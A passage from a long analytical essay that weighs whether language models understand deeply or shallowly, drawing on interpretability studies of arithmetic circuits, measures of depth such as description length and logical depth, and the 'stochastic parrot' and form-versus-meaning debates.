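cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1 for the correct answer. With k = 14 alone, however, an answer that is 8 too high would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish the two reliably. The wrong answer also scores high at k = 41 and 42, but it scores −0.99 at k = 35 and −0.42 at k = 52. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and the wrong one gets 1.40.

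So this network also adds up contributions from several frequencies, and no single frequency gives a clear result. It differs from a bag of heuristics because the same few formulas apply to all 12,769 questions, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each range or pair of numbers.

The interventions support this account more fully in this network than in any of the language models. The first identity requires the two products to have equal weight, and for k = 14 Nanda and colleagues measured weights of 44.6 and 43.6. They replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas that each use a single frequency, and accuracy did not change. The network's predictions improved when they removed all but the five frequencies from the output, and became worse than guessing when they removed the directions for those five. But according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, no one has isolated how the neurons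 carry out the multiplication, even in this network.

Nanda and colleagues used the formula to follow the change during training. They measured loss, which is lower when predictions are better, in two new ways. For restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the output, so this loss falls as the formula begins to work. For excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and tested the network on its training questions. Removing them does little harm if the network has memorised the answers, but raises the loss if it relies on the formula.

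| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen questions | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Forming the formula | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleaning up | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network had therefore learned the formula well before it did well on unseen questions. Its memorised answers still interfered until the final phase, when training removed them. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks the weights, caused this removal because the formula needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not switch from the memorised answers to the formula.

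Nikankin and colleagues found no such replacement in Pythia. The final model's rule-following neurons appeared gradually, and at earlier checkpoints they already accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution from all rule-following neurons. But the analysis began at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint examined that was good at arithmetic, so it could have missed an earlier change.

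Small networks don't always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, and that networks without attention use many more frequencies than transformers do. It proposes that these different networks all implement one abstract algorithm.

A researcher can also miss a network's algorithm by describing the network in the wrong terms. Networks that learn to multiply on a dial seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the networks with the wrong kind of wave. When the number of positions is prime, each number other than zero can be written as a power of a suitable base, and multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. With seven positions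 and a base of 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which wraps round to 5. When the waves are defined over these exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies and has a clear method.

### Errors, growth and reach

Mistakes can help identify a method if they occur where one of its rules fails. For example, 35 + 45 is 80, but a program that doesn't carry answers 70, which is ten too low. Another program rounds each number to the nearest ten, with fives rounded up, and checks the last digit of the sum separately. Its estimate is 90, which already has the correct last digit, so it answers 90, which is ten too high.

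When GPT-J answers an addition problem with a wrong number, it is ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to ten or more, so failures to carry don't explain them. The researchers attribute the errors to the final layers, where answers that differ by ten get similar scores and smaller numbers get a slight advantage. A path that estimates the size of the answer too roughly could also produce errors of ten. Researchers could test this by checking whether mistakes cluster at the edges of the ranges that individual neurons respond to.

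*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzes a one-layer transformer that processes the digits of long numbers in parallel and uses different methods for different positions. These methods explain why the network did badly on one rare kind of sum.

Another test is to increase the range of numbers and see what new parts the network needs. A bag of heuristics would need new rules for each new range, while a dial for the last digit would work unchanged. None of the studies of addition in language models compared different ranges. GPT-J does seem to represent numbers from 100 upwards separately, which suggests that its method doesn't simply extend to them. Counting neurons would not be enough to tell a bag of heuristics from an algorithm, because even the exact circuit for carrying grows from 6 rules to 21 when the numbers double in length. Researchers would also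 need to check whether the new rules follow the same template as the old ones.

Success beyond the range of the training data would be the strongest evidence against separately learned rules. The network of Nanda and colleagues can't be tested this way, because it has no tokens for numbers above 112. Its formula is general only in that it treats all its inputs alike. For language models, the result also depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that processes numbers one digit at a time might use a different method.

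These studies examined how language models from 2024 or earlier produce an answer in a single token. A model that writes out its working can add long numbers one column at a time, using only a memorised table for single digits and the carry it has just written down. Each step could then come from a bag of heuristics, even though the written steps together follow the addition algorithm taught in school.

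## Is the difference between deep and shallow one of kind or of degree?

It is hard to call a model simply deep or shallow if it adds long numbers by the school method but looks up each single-digit sum in a memorised table. One response is to treat depth as a quantity. There are at least three ways to measure it: how many situations a regularity covers, how much it shortens a description of the data, and how much computation it takes to reconstruct the data from that shorter description.

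### Three scales

Range, the number of situations in which a regularity holds, is the most familiar of these. A regularity can hold beyond a learner's coverage, the set of inputs the learner can reach by swapping familiar fragments. But range is harder to measure than it sounds, as a long argument about interpolation and extrapolation shows. A system interpolates when it handles new cases among its training examples, and extrapolates when it handles cases beyond them.

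In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn describes two ways to separate interpolation from extrapolation. The first joins up the outermost training examples and counts everything inside as interpolation. When each input consists of more than about a hundred numbers, as a picture does, almost every new input falls outside, so nearly everything a network does is extrapolation. The second assumes that real pictures occupy only a thin, curved part of the space of possible pictures. Measured along that surface, most new pictures lie between training examples, so the same network is mostly interpolating. The range of a system therefore depends partly on how a researcher describes its inputs.

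Compression has an exact measure, called minimum description length. Let D be the data and H a hypothesis about them. The total description length is

L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number it takes to fill in what the hypothesis leaves open. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. It captures a regularity only if that total is smaller than L(D), the length of a plain list of the data. A look-up table that stores every item saves nothing.

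In an example with invented figures, an astronomer records 1,000 positions of a planet during one orbit, each as a 20-bit number, so a plain list takes 20,000 bits. Random errors affect the last 5 bits of each number, and no hypothesis can predict those bits. A curve with 50 fitted terms takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 bits to state and leaves 5,000 bits of errors, for a total of 6,000. Newton's law of gravity, together with the mass of the sun, might take 300 bits. The planet's mass, starting position and starting velocity are seven more numbers, or 140 bits. With the same 5,000 bits of errors, the total is 5,440.

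The law barely beats the curve here, but the gap widens with eight planets. Each planet needs its own curve, so the curves take 48,000 bits in total. The law needs only seven new numbers per planet and takes 41,420 bits. Without the errors, which both descriptions have to list, the curves take 8,000 bits and the law takes 1,420. Compression therefore favors regularities with a wide range, but only if the data include enough different situations.

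Compression doesn't rule out shortcuts. Freeborn points out that a network that recognises objects by their backgrounds has compressed its training pictures, even though the regularity it found has little to do with the objects.

A million zeros compress better than any record of the planets, yet there is hardly anything to them. This is one reason to consider a third scale, logical depth, which dates from 1988. Its inventor, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes a deep object as one that contains evidence of a long computation. Imagine a computer that runs programs typed at random, so that a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints the string x and stops, and let Pₜ(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t steps deep with b bits of confidence if

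Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

If b is 20, for example, a random program that prints x has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finishing within t steps.

A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is shallow too, because no program for it is much shorter than the record itself, and copying out the record is fast. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since no known program for them is both short and fast, though Bennett had no proof that they are deep. Even an old rock may be shallow, because its history may have been so uneventful that a computer could simulate it quickly.

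### Ranking four systems

The three scales can put the same systems in different orders. Consider these four:

- A large n-gram table with no limit on n, like the one behind Infini-gram, which has to keep the whole text it draws on.
- A pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks like coin tosses but follows entirely from a starting number. This one is 1,000 bits long, including the starting number, and prints a million bits at 1,000 steps each.
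- The fitted curves for the eight planets.
- Newton's law, applied to the same planets.

| System | Range | Compression | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram table | 2nd | 4th | 4th |
| Pseudo-random generator | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| Fitted curves | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Newton's law | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |

Newton's law applies to anything with mass, from falling stones to moons and tides. The n-gram table gives a prediction for almost any text in its language, though often a bad one. The curves work for eight planets between the recorded dates but soon give absurd predictions outside them. The generator describes only one sequence.

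The generator compresses its data to 0.1% of their original length, the law to 26% and the curves to 30%, while the table doesn't compress its data at all. Using the table only requires looking up values, and using the curves requires adding 50 terms for each position. The law takes more computation because the planets also pull on each other, so a program has to calculate their motion in many small steps.

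The generator takes a billion steps. To print the same million bits in half the time, a program would have to store about half of them, which would make it about 500,000 bits longer. The output is therefore half a billion steps deep with about 500,000 bits of confidence, if no shortcut exists. The simplest generators do have a shortcut, because they repeatedly multiply by one number and add another, and doing this a thousand times is the same as doing it once with different numbers.

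Newton's law ranks above the table and the curves on every scale, so people can call it deeper than either without saying which scale they mean. For the other four pairs, the order depends on the scale. A single measure of depth would require deciding how much each scale should count, which the definitions don't specify. The generator is the most awkward case because it comes first on two scales, yet few people would call its output a deep regularity, since knowing the generator helps with nothing else.

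The computation column ranks the work that each system does itself, which may be much less than the depth of its output. Bennett writes in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) that copying a deep object hardly changes its depth. A table that contains a difficult proof can therefore output something deep by lookup. Bennett also reports that a fast process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability. So if a language model quickly writes something deep, most of the depth probably came from its training data or its prompt.

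The second complication is that the generator compresses well only for someone who can find the program. The definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore sets a limit T on running time. It takes the program that gives the shortest description within that limit and splits the total into two parts:

MDL_T(X) = S_T(X) + H_T(X)

The epiplexity, S_T, is the amount of structure that an observer can find in the data X within the time limit, and H_T is the amount that still looks random. An observer with enough time can describe the generator's whole output in about 1,000 bits. But if no program that runs within the limit can distinguish that output from coin tosses, S_T is close to zero and H_T is close to a million bits. The generator then drops from first place on compression to joint last with the table. A language model also has limited time to learn and compute, so its training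 data can contain regularities that it cannot find.

### From Brahe to Gauss

Freeborn holds that understanding comes in degrees, and illustrates this with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe could say where Mars had been and estimate its position between two observations. Kepler derived such positions from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss explained that the force weakens this way because a field spreading evenly from a point in three dimensions covers spheres whose area grows with the square of their radius. Each successor understood more than his predecessor because he derived the earlier regularity from a more general one.

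On this view, a system understands a property of its target if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to the target, and the system can derive predictions from the model. Freeborn thinks neural networks often have this kind of understanding, but in a form he calls fractured. Their knowledge consists of locally reliable pieces that often don't correspond to the target's natural variables and are united by few general principles.

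This also helps answer the complaint that neural networks only fit curves, which Freeborn accepts is literally true of many of them. A standard simple network computes a surface made of flat patches joined at the edges, and training adjusts the patches to fit the data. But this is as true of good networks as of bad ones, so it doesn't settle how far a network can generalise.

At the bottom of Freeborn's scale is pure memorising, which compresses nothing and counts as no understanding. The scale therefore has one difference in kind, between no understanding and some understanding. Few models fall on the "no understanding" side in practice, because even a table of word pairs compresses text to some extent. His examples are small networks with well-defined tasks. For language models, he thinks researchers first have to ask whether a model understands language, and then whether this gives it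 any understanding of the world.

### Patterns without words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the contrast between pattern matching and thinking that people usually imply when they say a model "only matches patterns". Their evidence is an experiment in which they replaced most of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, in English passages with invented words, but kept the word order, small words such as "the" and endings such as "-ed". In one unpublished text, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Given the surrounding passage, which was just as garbled, language models could translate the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair".

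Another passage came from a sports report published on the day of the test, so no model could have seen it in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, recognised American football from the sentence patterns and the numbers, which the researchers had left in. It correctly described a one-year deal for $12 million but named the wrong teams. In a third example, someone asked whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated this as a question about the flavouring MSG. When the researchers put back only the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

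Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain these results with a theory of language in which patterns range from very specific to very general. "Kick the bucket" is a fixed phrase, "jog ___ memory" has one gap, and the pattern behind "He baked her a muffin" consists entirely of gaps. This series has no point where patterns end and rules begin. They also cite evidence that human thinking is graded in a similar way. Adults who can define an even number sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number, and some people leave out triangles with three unequal sides when asked to pick out triangles.

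The evidence from nonsense consists mainly of selected examples and a rough measure of how closely the translations of 150 passages resembled the originals. The argument also depends on a broad use of "pattern matching". Under the definition of Chang and colleagues, a learner can swap two fragments only if it saw both of them in training. No model had seen "dwushed" used like "dragged", so the translations seem to need more than pattern matching in that narrow sense. They are good evidence that matching patterns can involve a lot of abstraction, which makes it misleading to say that models "only" match patterns, but they are weaker evidence about thinking in general. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas themselves believe that people overcome some limits of pattern matching with tools such as numerals, diagrams and language.

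### Kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to see connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, as the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet does.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and, in some networks, keeps the facts up to date. Their main example is the board in Othello-GPT.
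- Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule, as in the small network that learned to add by using waves.

These are differences in kind between mechanisms, but Beckmann and Queloz think it is a mistake to ask which kind language models as a class belong to. A single model contains mechanisms of every quality and runs many of them in parallel, as Claude does when it adds 36 and 59 along two paths. Recalling a fact can also involve parallel paths. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of basketball and lowers those of other sports.

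They also cite a study that looks for this mixture across a whole model by measuring how much the model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. The average rises sharply when the changes affect weights that many inputs rely on, but barely moves when they affect weights that only a few inputs use. When the researchers removed the parts that only a few inputs use, the model became much worse at reciting texts and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. This supports the distinction between general and narrow mechanisms, although the measure is continuous and researchers have to choose the threshold that separates them.

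Some mechanisms also fall between the three kinds. An induction head, for example, is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. If "Michael Jordan" occurred earlier in a text and "Michael" appears again, the head raises the score of "Jordan". It works equally well on random tokens, so it is a general procedure. But Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, because it connects no facts.

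Their list might also be too short. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a system can track the state of a world and the rules by which it changes and still lack an important kind of understanding. One of their examples is an imaginary computer, made of falling dominoes, that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641 and notices that one domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by saying that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either. A far better explanation is that 641 is prime and this domino is in a row that falls only when the machine finds a divisor.

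Another example is a famous one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For such a prime p, the proof considers all the ways to write

p = x² + 4yz

with positive whole numbers. For p = 13, the possible values of (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z turns the first into the second and leaves the third unchanged. The proof shows that the number of solutions is always odd, so at least one must be left over with y = z, and then p = x² + (2y)². Here 13 = 3² + 2². Checking the steps is fairly easy, but many mathematicians who can do so still find it hard to see why anyone would begin with that equation.

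Their last example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. They argue that understanding the theory requires both picturing the jumps and knowing that Bohr introduced them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

One could reply that a world model might include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any idea can count as a state, no evidence could count against the claim that a system understands something through a world model. This worry seems exaggerated, at least for neural networks. A researcher who suspects that a network has a variable for primality can copy its supposed value from a run on 641 into a run on 640, and reject the hypothesis if the output doesn't change as predicted. Gupta and Pruthi's examples are more convincing as evidence that tracking states, checking a proof and knowing the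 reasons for a theory are different achievements. They don't claim that AI systems are incapable of any of them.

### Used or not used

There could still be a sharp difference at one point, because a network either uses some internal state as a stand-in for a thing in the world or it doesn't. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the debate, sets out two conditions for such a stand-in that many philosophers accept. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. For a world model, the survey adds that the relations between the states must mirror those between the things they stand for, and that the system's success must depend on this match.

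A stand-in must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", and one of its states represents whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can check whether that state was set to singular, then change it to plural and see whether the model writes "are". If the state was singular and the change produces "are", the model probably misrepresented the subject as singular. A 2-gram table could make the same mistake because "is" often follows "cabinet", but it can't have misrepresented the subject because nothing in it represents the subject. Adding entries would improve the table's predictions without adding a state that does. On this argument, a table differs in kind from a model with such a state, however similar their outputs are.

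Millière and Buckner draw a related distinction between reasoning steps that depend on particular content, such as writing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", and steps that apply to any content, such as concluding B from "if A then B" and A. They report that a transformer trained on small symbolic programs relied on shallow rules tied to particular content before it developed a general method for tracing which variable got its value from which.

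A network can use a stand-in on some inputs and rely on something else on others, which makes a yes-or-no answer difficult. Late in a game, Othello-GPT seems to have a second way to find legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that it drops its model of the board when simpler rules are enough, although the editing experiments suggest that it doesn't drop the model completely. A local world model like this can still meet Li and colleagues' criteria.

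Even on a single input, a model can use a regularity only partly. Both surveys discuss language models in which knowledge about the world can override a circuit for the logical form of an argument. For example, when two arguments are equally valid, a model is more likely to accept one that concludes that all apples are fruits than one that concludes that some apples are institutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts an argument when its total score is above zero. The logical circuit adds 2 to every valid argument. Other circuits add 1 if the content is plausible and subtract 3 if it is absurd. The argument about fruits scores 3 and the one about institutions scores −1, so the model accepts the first and rejects the second. The logical circuit adds 2 both times, but it doesn't always determine the answer. People show a similar effect, as Millière and Buckner point out,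 and few would conclude that people can't reason.

"Deep" and "shallow" usually describe whole models. For a whole model, the useful questions are how often it relies on a stand-in and how much the stand-in affects the output, and both are matters of degree. The mechanisms mixed together in a model can still differ in kind, just as a hybrid car has a petrol engine and an electric motor, neither of which is a weak version of the other. This is why interventions on individual circuits are worth doing.

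The balance can also change gradually during training. The network that learned to add with waves had both the formula and the memorised answers for thousands of passes through the data. During that time, it would have been only partly right to say that the network used the formula or that it used memorised answers.

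## What does the "stochastic parrot" description claim?

To call a language model a "stochastic parrot" is the best-known way to dismiss the whole of it as shallow, whatever mixture of mechanisms it contains. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors, but most of the reasoning behind it is a year older. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn what the language means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

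### The octopus on the telegraph line

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything about language that an observer can record, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. People use forms for a purpose, such as getting someone to open a window, and this purpose is the communicative intent. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of intents, and a pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intent, which usually takes knowledge of the situation as well as the language. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to put a hand inside their coat. Intents are always about something outside language, though it can be abstract or imaginary.

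In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B often answered messages about mangoes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A finds the reply meaningful only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, and A would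 discover the deception if she survived.

The argument has five steps:

1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern something outside language.
2. A language model learns only to predict strings of text, so its training data contain expressions but no intents.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to reconstruct the relation.
4. A language model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it reads.
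5. This will eventually show in its behaviour, because people keep finding new things to say about a changing world.

The first step is a definition, and the second was a fair description of the models of 2020. The argument depends on the third, which the octopus example illustrates but does not prove. Bender and Koller say the octopus must eventually fail because it would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a short procedure can sometimes replace memorisation, as it does in the carrying program, which answers sums of any length. The dispute is over whether text could lead a learner to something similar for ropes and bears.

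"Climbing towards NLU" also cites research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard them from a person in the room but not from a screen. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but they are weak evidence about a system trained on trillions of tokens.

At least one prediction from the fifth step has failed. Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, which in one attempt produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also gave it the prompt "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it produced seven, six, ten, five and a passage with no number, and they argued that such problems were beyond "any pure LM". GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text, later got most sums of this kind right.

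That failure doesn't refute the fourth step, since a critic can still say that GPT-J adds without knowing what numbers are for. Bender and Koller would similarly infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding if models trained only on separate texts in two languages translated as well as models trained on translated pairs. Because this reasoning stops good behaviour from counting against the argument, critics can't cite bad behaviour as evidence for it.

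They also say the argument doesn't apply to a system that learns from text paired with photographs, or from sentences that people have labelled as implying one another, because such data go beyond form. Current assistants learn from images, human judgements and problems with checkable answers, so the argument's second step no longer fully describes them.

### The passage from 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, is mostly about the costs and risks of ever larger models. The short passage that introduces the term makes several separate claims.

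One claim is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is roughly true of pretraining, where the training data contains only transcripts of other people's conversations. It is less true of later stages, in which people judge the model's own replies.

The passage infers from this that a model's text has no basis in communicative intent, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Whether a model has intents depends heavily on what counts as an intent, but researchers can investigate whether it has a world model. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone, so nobody can infer from the training data that a model lacks a world model. This result doesn't show that the large language models of 2021 had world models, for which the evidence is much more mixed.

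The passage also describes how a language model works, as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". The description of stitching fits a 3-gram model very well. Simple word statistics also explain a good deal of what larger models predict, but no one has shown that the rest of their predictions come from stitching too.

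The last claim is that readers find sense and intent in fluent text whatever its source. People formed attachments to ELIZA, a very simple chat program from the 1960s, even when they knew what it was. This is the best supported of the claims and a good reason to distrust impressions of a chatbot. But readers would also find sense and intent in text from a system with a detailed world model, so we can't infer from this claim what a model contains.

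### How the authors explain it now

In a May blog post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) says the phrase is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. She considers the 2020 paper the nearest thing to an argument for it. She allows that models trained on both images and text may meet that paper's definition of meaning, though only thinly.

In March 2026, Margaret Mitchell limited the phrase "stochastic parrot" to language models, as distinct from "AI". On that reading, it doesn't directly describe a product that combines a language model with a search engine or a program that checks answers. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term "AI" altogether, arguing that people use it as if it named a coherent set of technologies, when it does not.

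Bender's explanation fits part of the 2021 passage. If "meaning" has its 2020 definition, then a text-only model makes no reference to meaning as long as the third step holds, and finding a board inside a network does not change that. But a description can still be false. Anyone can check the description "The shop is empty" by looking inside. The passage gives no special definition of "any model of the world", so the many readers who took those words as testable had good reason to.

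Some of Bender's other remarks also sound empirical. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is wrong, because GPT-4 got nearly all ordinary two-digit sums right, far more than random answers would. She may have meant that nothing in the process is directed at truth, which is easier to defend for pretraining than for later training on checkable problems.

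### Seven claims under one name

People who repeat the phrase often mean something else by it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, separates seven claims the phrase is used for and gives a verdict on each.

| Name in the post | Claim about language models | Verdict in the post | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They are only Markov chains over tokens | Dead | Empirical, once someone defines the state |
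| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent skill is brittle and collapses when conditions change | Ill or dead | Empirical |
| Unreasoning | They lack the internal process that reasoning requires | Ill or dead | Empirical, once someone names the process |
| Frozen | They can't really update their beliefs | Dead | Partly definitional |
| Teleological | They have no real goals | Ill | Partly definitional |
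| Social-normative | They can't be answerable for what they say | Caged and unkillable | Definitional and social |
| Spiritual | They lack a non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Unkillable | Untestable |

Separating the claims is useful because otherwise a critic who loses on one can move to another without saying so. But several of the verdicts are too hasty.

The post rejects the Markovian claim, arguing that even GPT-2 had internal states that no Markov process could describe. This overlooks the proof by Zekri and colleagues that a language model is a Markov process if the state is the whole context window, so only the short-context version of the claim is false.

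The post cites world models and success in research mathematics as evidence against the charge of brittleness. It also points out that evolution, an optimisation process, produced human thought. This answers the claim that optimisation can't produce reasoning, but not evidence that a particular model is brittle. The strongest models of 2026 cope with most altered problems, while some openly available ones still do much worse on them. The charge of brittleness is therefore weak for the strongest models but still fairly strong for those openly available ones.

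The verdict on reasoning has the same fault. The post says that research on the inside of networks has refuted many versions of this claim, but that research has found different mechanisms in different networks, so it doesn't support a verdict on language models as a class. A small network adds with a general formula, while Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to rely partly on a narrow rule for 6 + 9.

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt. The post is therefore wrong to excuse Bender and her co-authors on frozen beliefs by saying that this evidence came out after their paper. Such learning can be substantial, as GPT-4's improvement on base-9 sums showed. Whether a system has changed its beliefs when its weights stay the same depends on how we define a change of belief, so "dead" is too strong here.

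Goals raise a similar problem. The post cites signs that some models develop goal-like internal structures without being trained to, but acknowledges that a critic can always reply that these aren't genuine goals. The social claim is that reasoning means giving reasons to other people and taking responsibility for them. The post points out that a perfect reasoner could fail this test if society refused to give it that role, so the claim has little to do with whether a model is deep or shallow. The post also says that no serious critic holds the spiritual claim.

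Surprisingly, the list of seven claims omits the 2020 paper's claim that form alone can't determine meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* mentions that paper only in a footnote, although Bender regards it as the main source of argument. Another footnote describes how the stochastic parrot authors' views have diverged since 2021. In a 2025 book, Bender and Alex Hanna reject words like "understanding" for language models and call them souped-up autocomplete. In a paper from the same year, Margaret Mitchell and others warn against autonomous agents and assume abilities far beyond parroting.

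### Meaning as a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that meaning depends on a link to things in the world. The phrase "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense even though nobody has ever seen one. Their main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use a scent as one. We would recognise all of these as stamps, so the concept can't come from the stamps we have seen. The common feature is that someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered.

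Conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, as "postage stamp" relates to payment, letters and delivery. Referring to something in the world is an optional part of meaning. On this theory, whether a language model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which nobody can determine from its training data or design. Text can convey these relations because human concepts shaped it, much as people could infer gravity from the moon's path because gravity shaped that path.

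Piantadosi and Hill admit that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but they compare it to people who had a concept of water before anyone knew that water is H₂O. In response to the point about intent, they argue that if a model's sentences arise from internal states with the right conceptual roles, then the model means something by them, and it probably does some rudimentary planning as well.

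Their examples weaken the 2020 paper's argument less than they seem to. Bender and Koller define meaning through communicative intent, not reference to objects, and they explicitly allow intents about imaginary worlds. Someone who mentions an aphid-sized accordion still has something in mind. The real disagreement is about whether relations between internal states can ever be enough for meaning. Bender and Koller had already replied that similarity between words is only a weak reflection of meaning, and that a representation that can't help anyone build a catapult falls short of meaning.

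Piantadosi and Hill cite two results that suggest a compromise. Models trained on text reproduce much of the geometry of colours (which colours are close to which). Given a few examples that link words to actual colours, they can match the remaining words to colours. Text may therefore supply most of the structure, and a few links to the world may be enough to determine what that structure is about. A text-only model would still lack those links, but it would be much closer to meaning than the octopus story implies.

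Another reply, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen, accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that each speaker needs contact with the thing referred to. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that has long used the name, and a model that learns from the community's texts may inherit the reference too. A critic can answer that people inherit reference by taking part in the community, and that learning from its texts doesn't count as taking part. This dispute makes a model's social role relevant to meaning.

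### What can form determine?

Bender and Koller also describe a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program. The code doesn't show what running it does, but programmers also write unit tests, short checks such as "assert x == 3" that give the expected result. Bender and Koller concede that the model could learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

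*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a learner can learn from such assertions. The learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It succeeds if it can represent every expression so that the representations show which expressions have the same value in each context.

They prove that the learner can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it is valid. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and represents an expression by the first string with the same value. In a language of simple sums, it would represent both "2+6" and "3+5" as "8".

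In their second theorem, they prove that this can become impossible when values depend on context. Suppose each program in a language prints whether some number n is smaller than a secret number K, which is the same in all the programs and may be infinite. The learner checks n = 5, 100 and 1,000, and each time the comparison has the same value as "True". K could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, which would make the comparison false for n = 2,000. However many numbers the learner checks, it can't rule out a K just above the largest one.

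Merrill and colleagues think this strengthens the case that assertions aren't enough, though they make no strong claims about natural language. The standard of success is very strict, since one mistake in infinitely many contexts counts as failure. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 checks are enough, because each can halve the range in which K might lie. A learner that could run the programs but not look up K would fail in the same way, so the obstacle is finite evidence more than a lack of contact with the world. The positive theorem is also limited, because it excludes languages with words like "it" and the learner discovers only which expressions are equal, not their values.

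The newest formal support for the 2020 paper uses probabilities instead of perfect accuracy. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, split a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker means into two parts:

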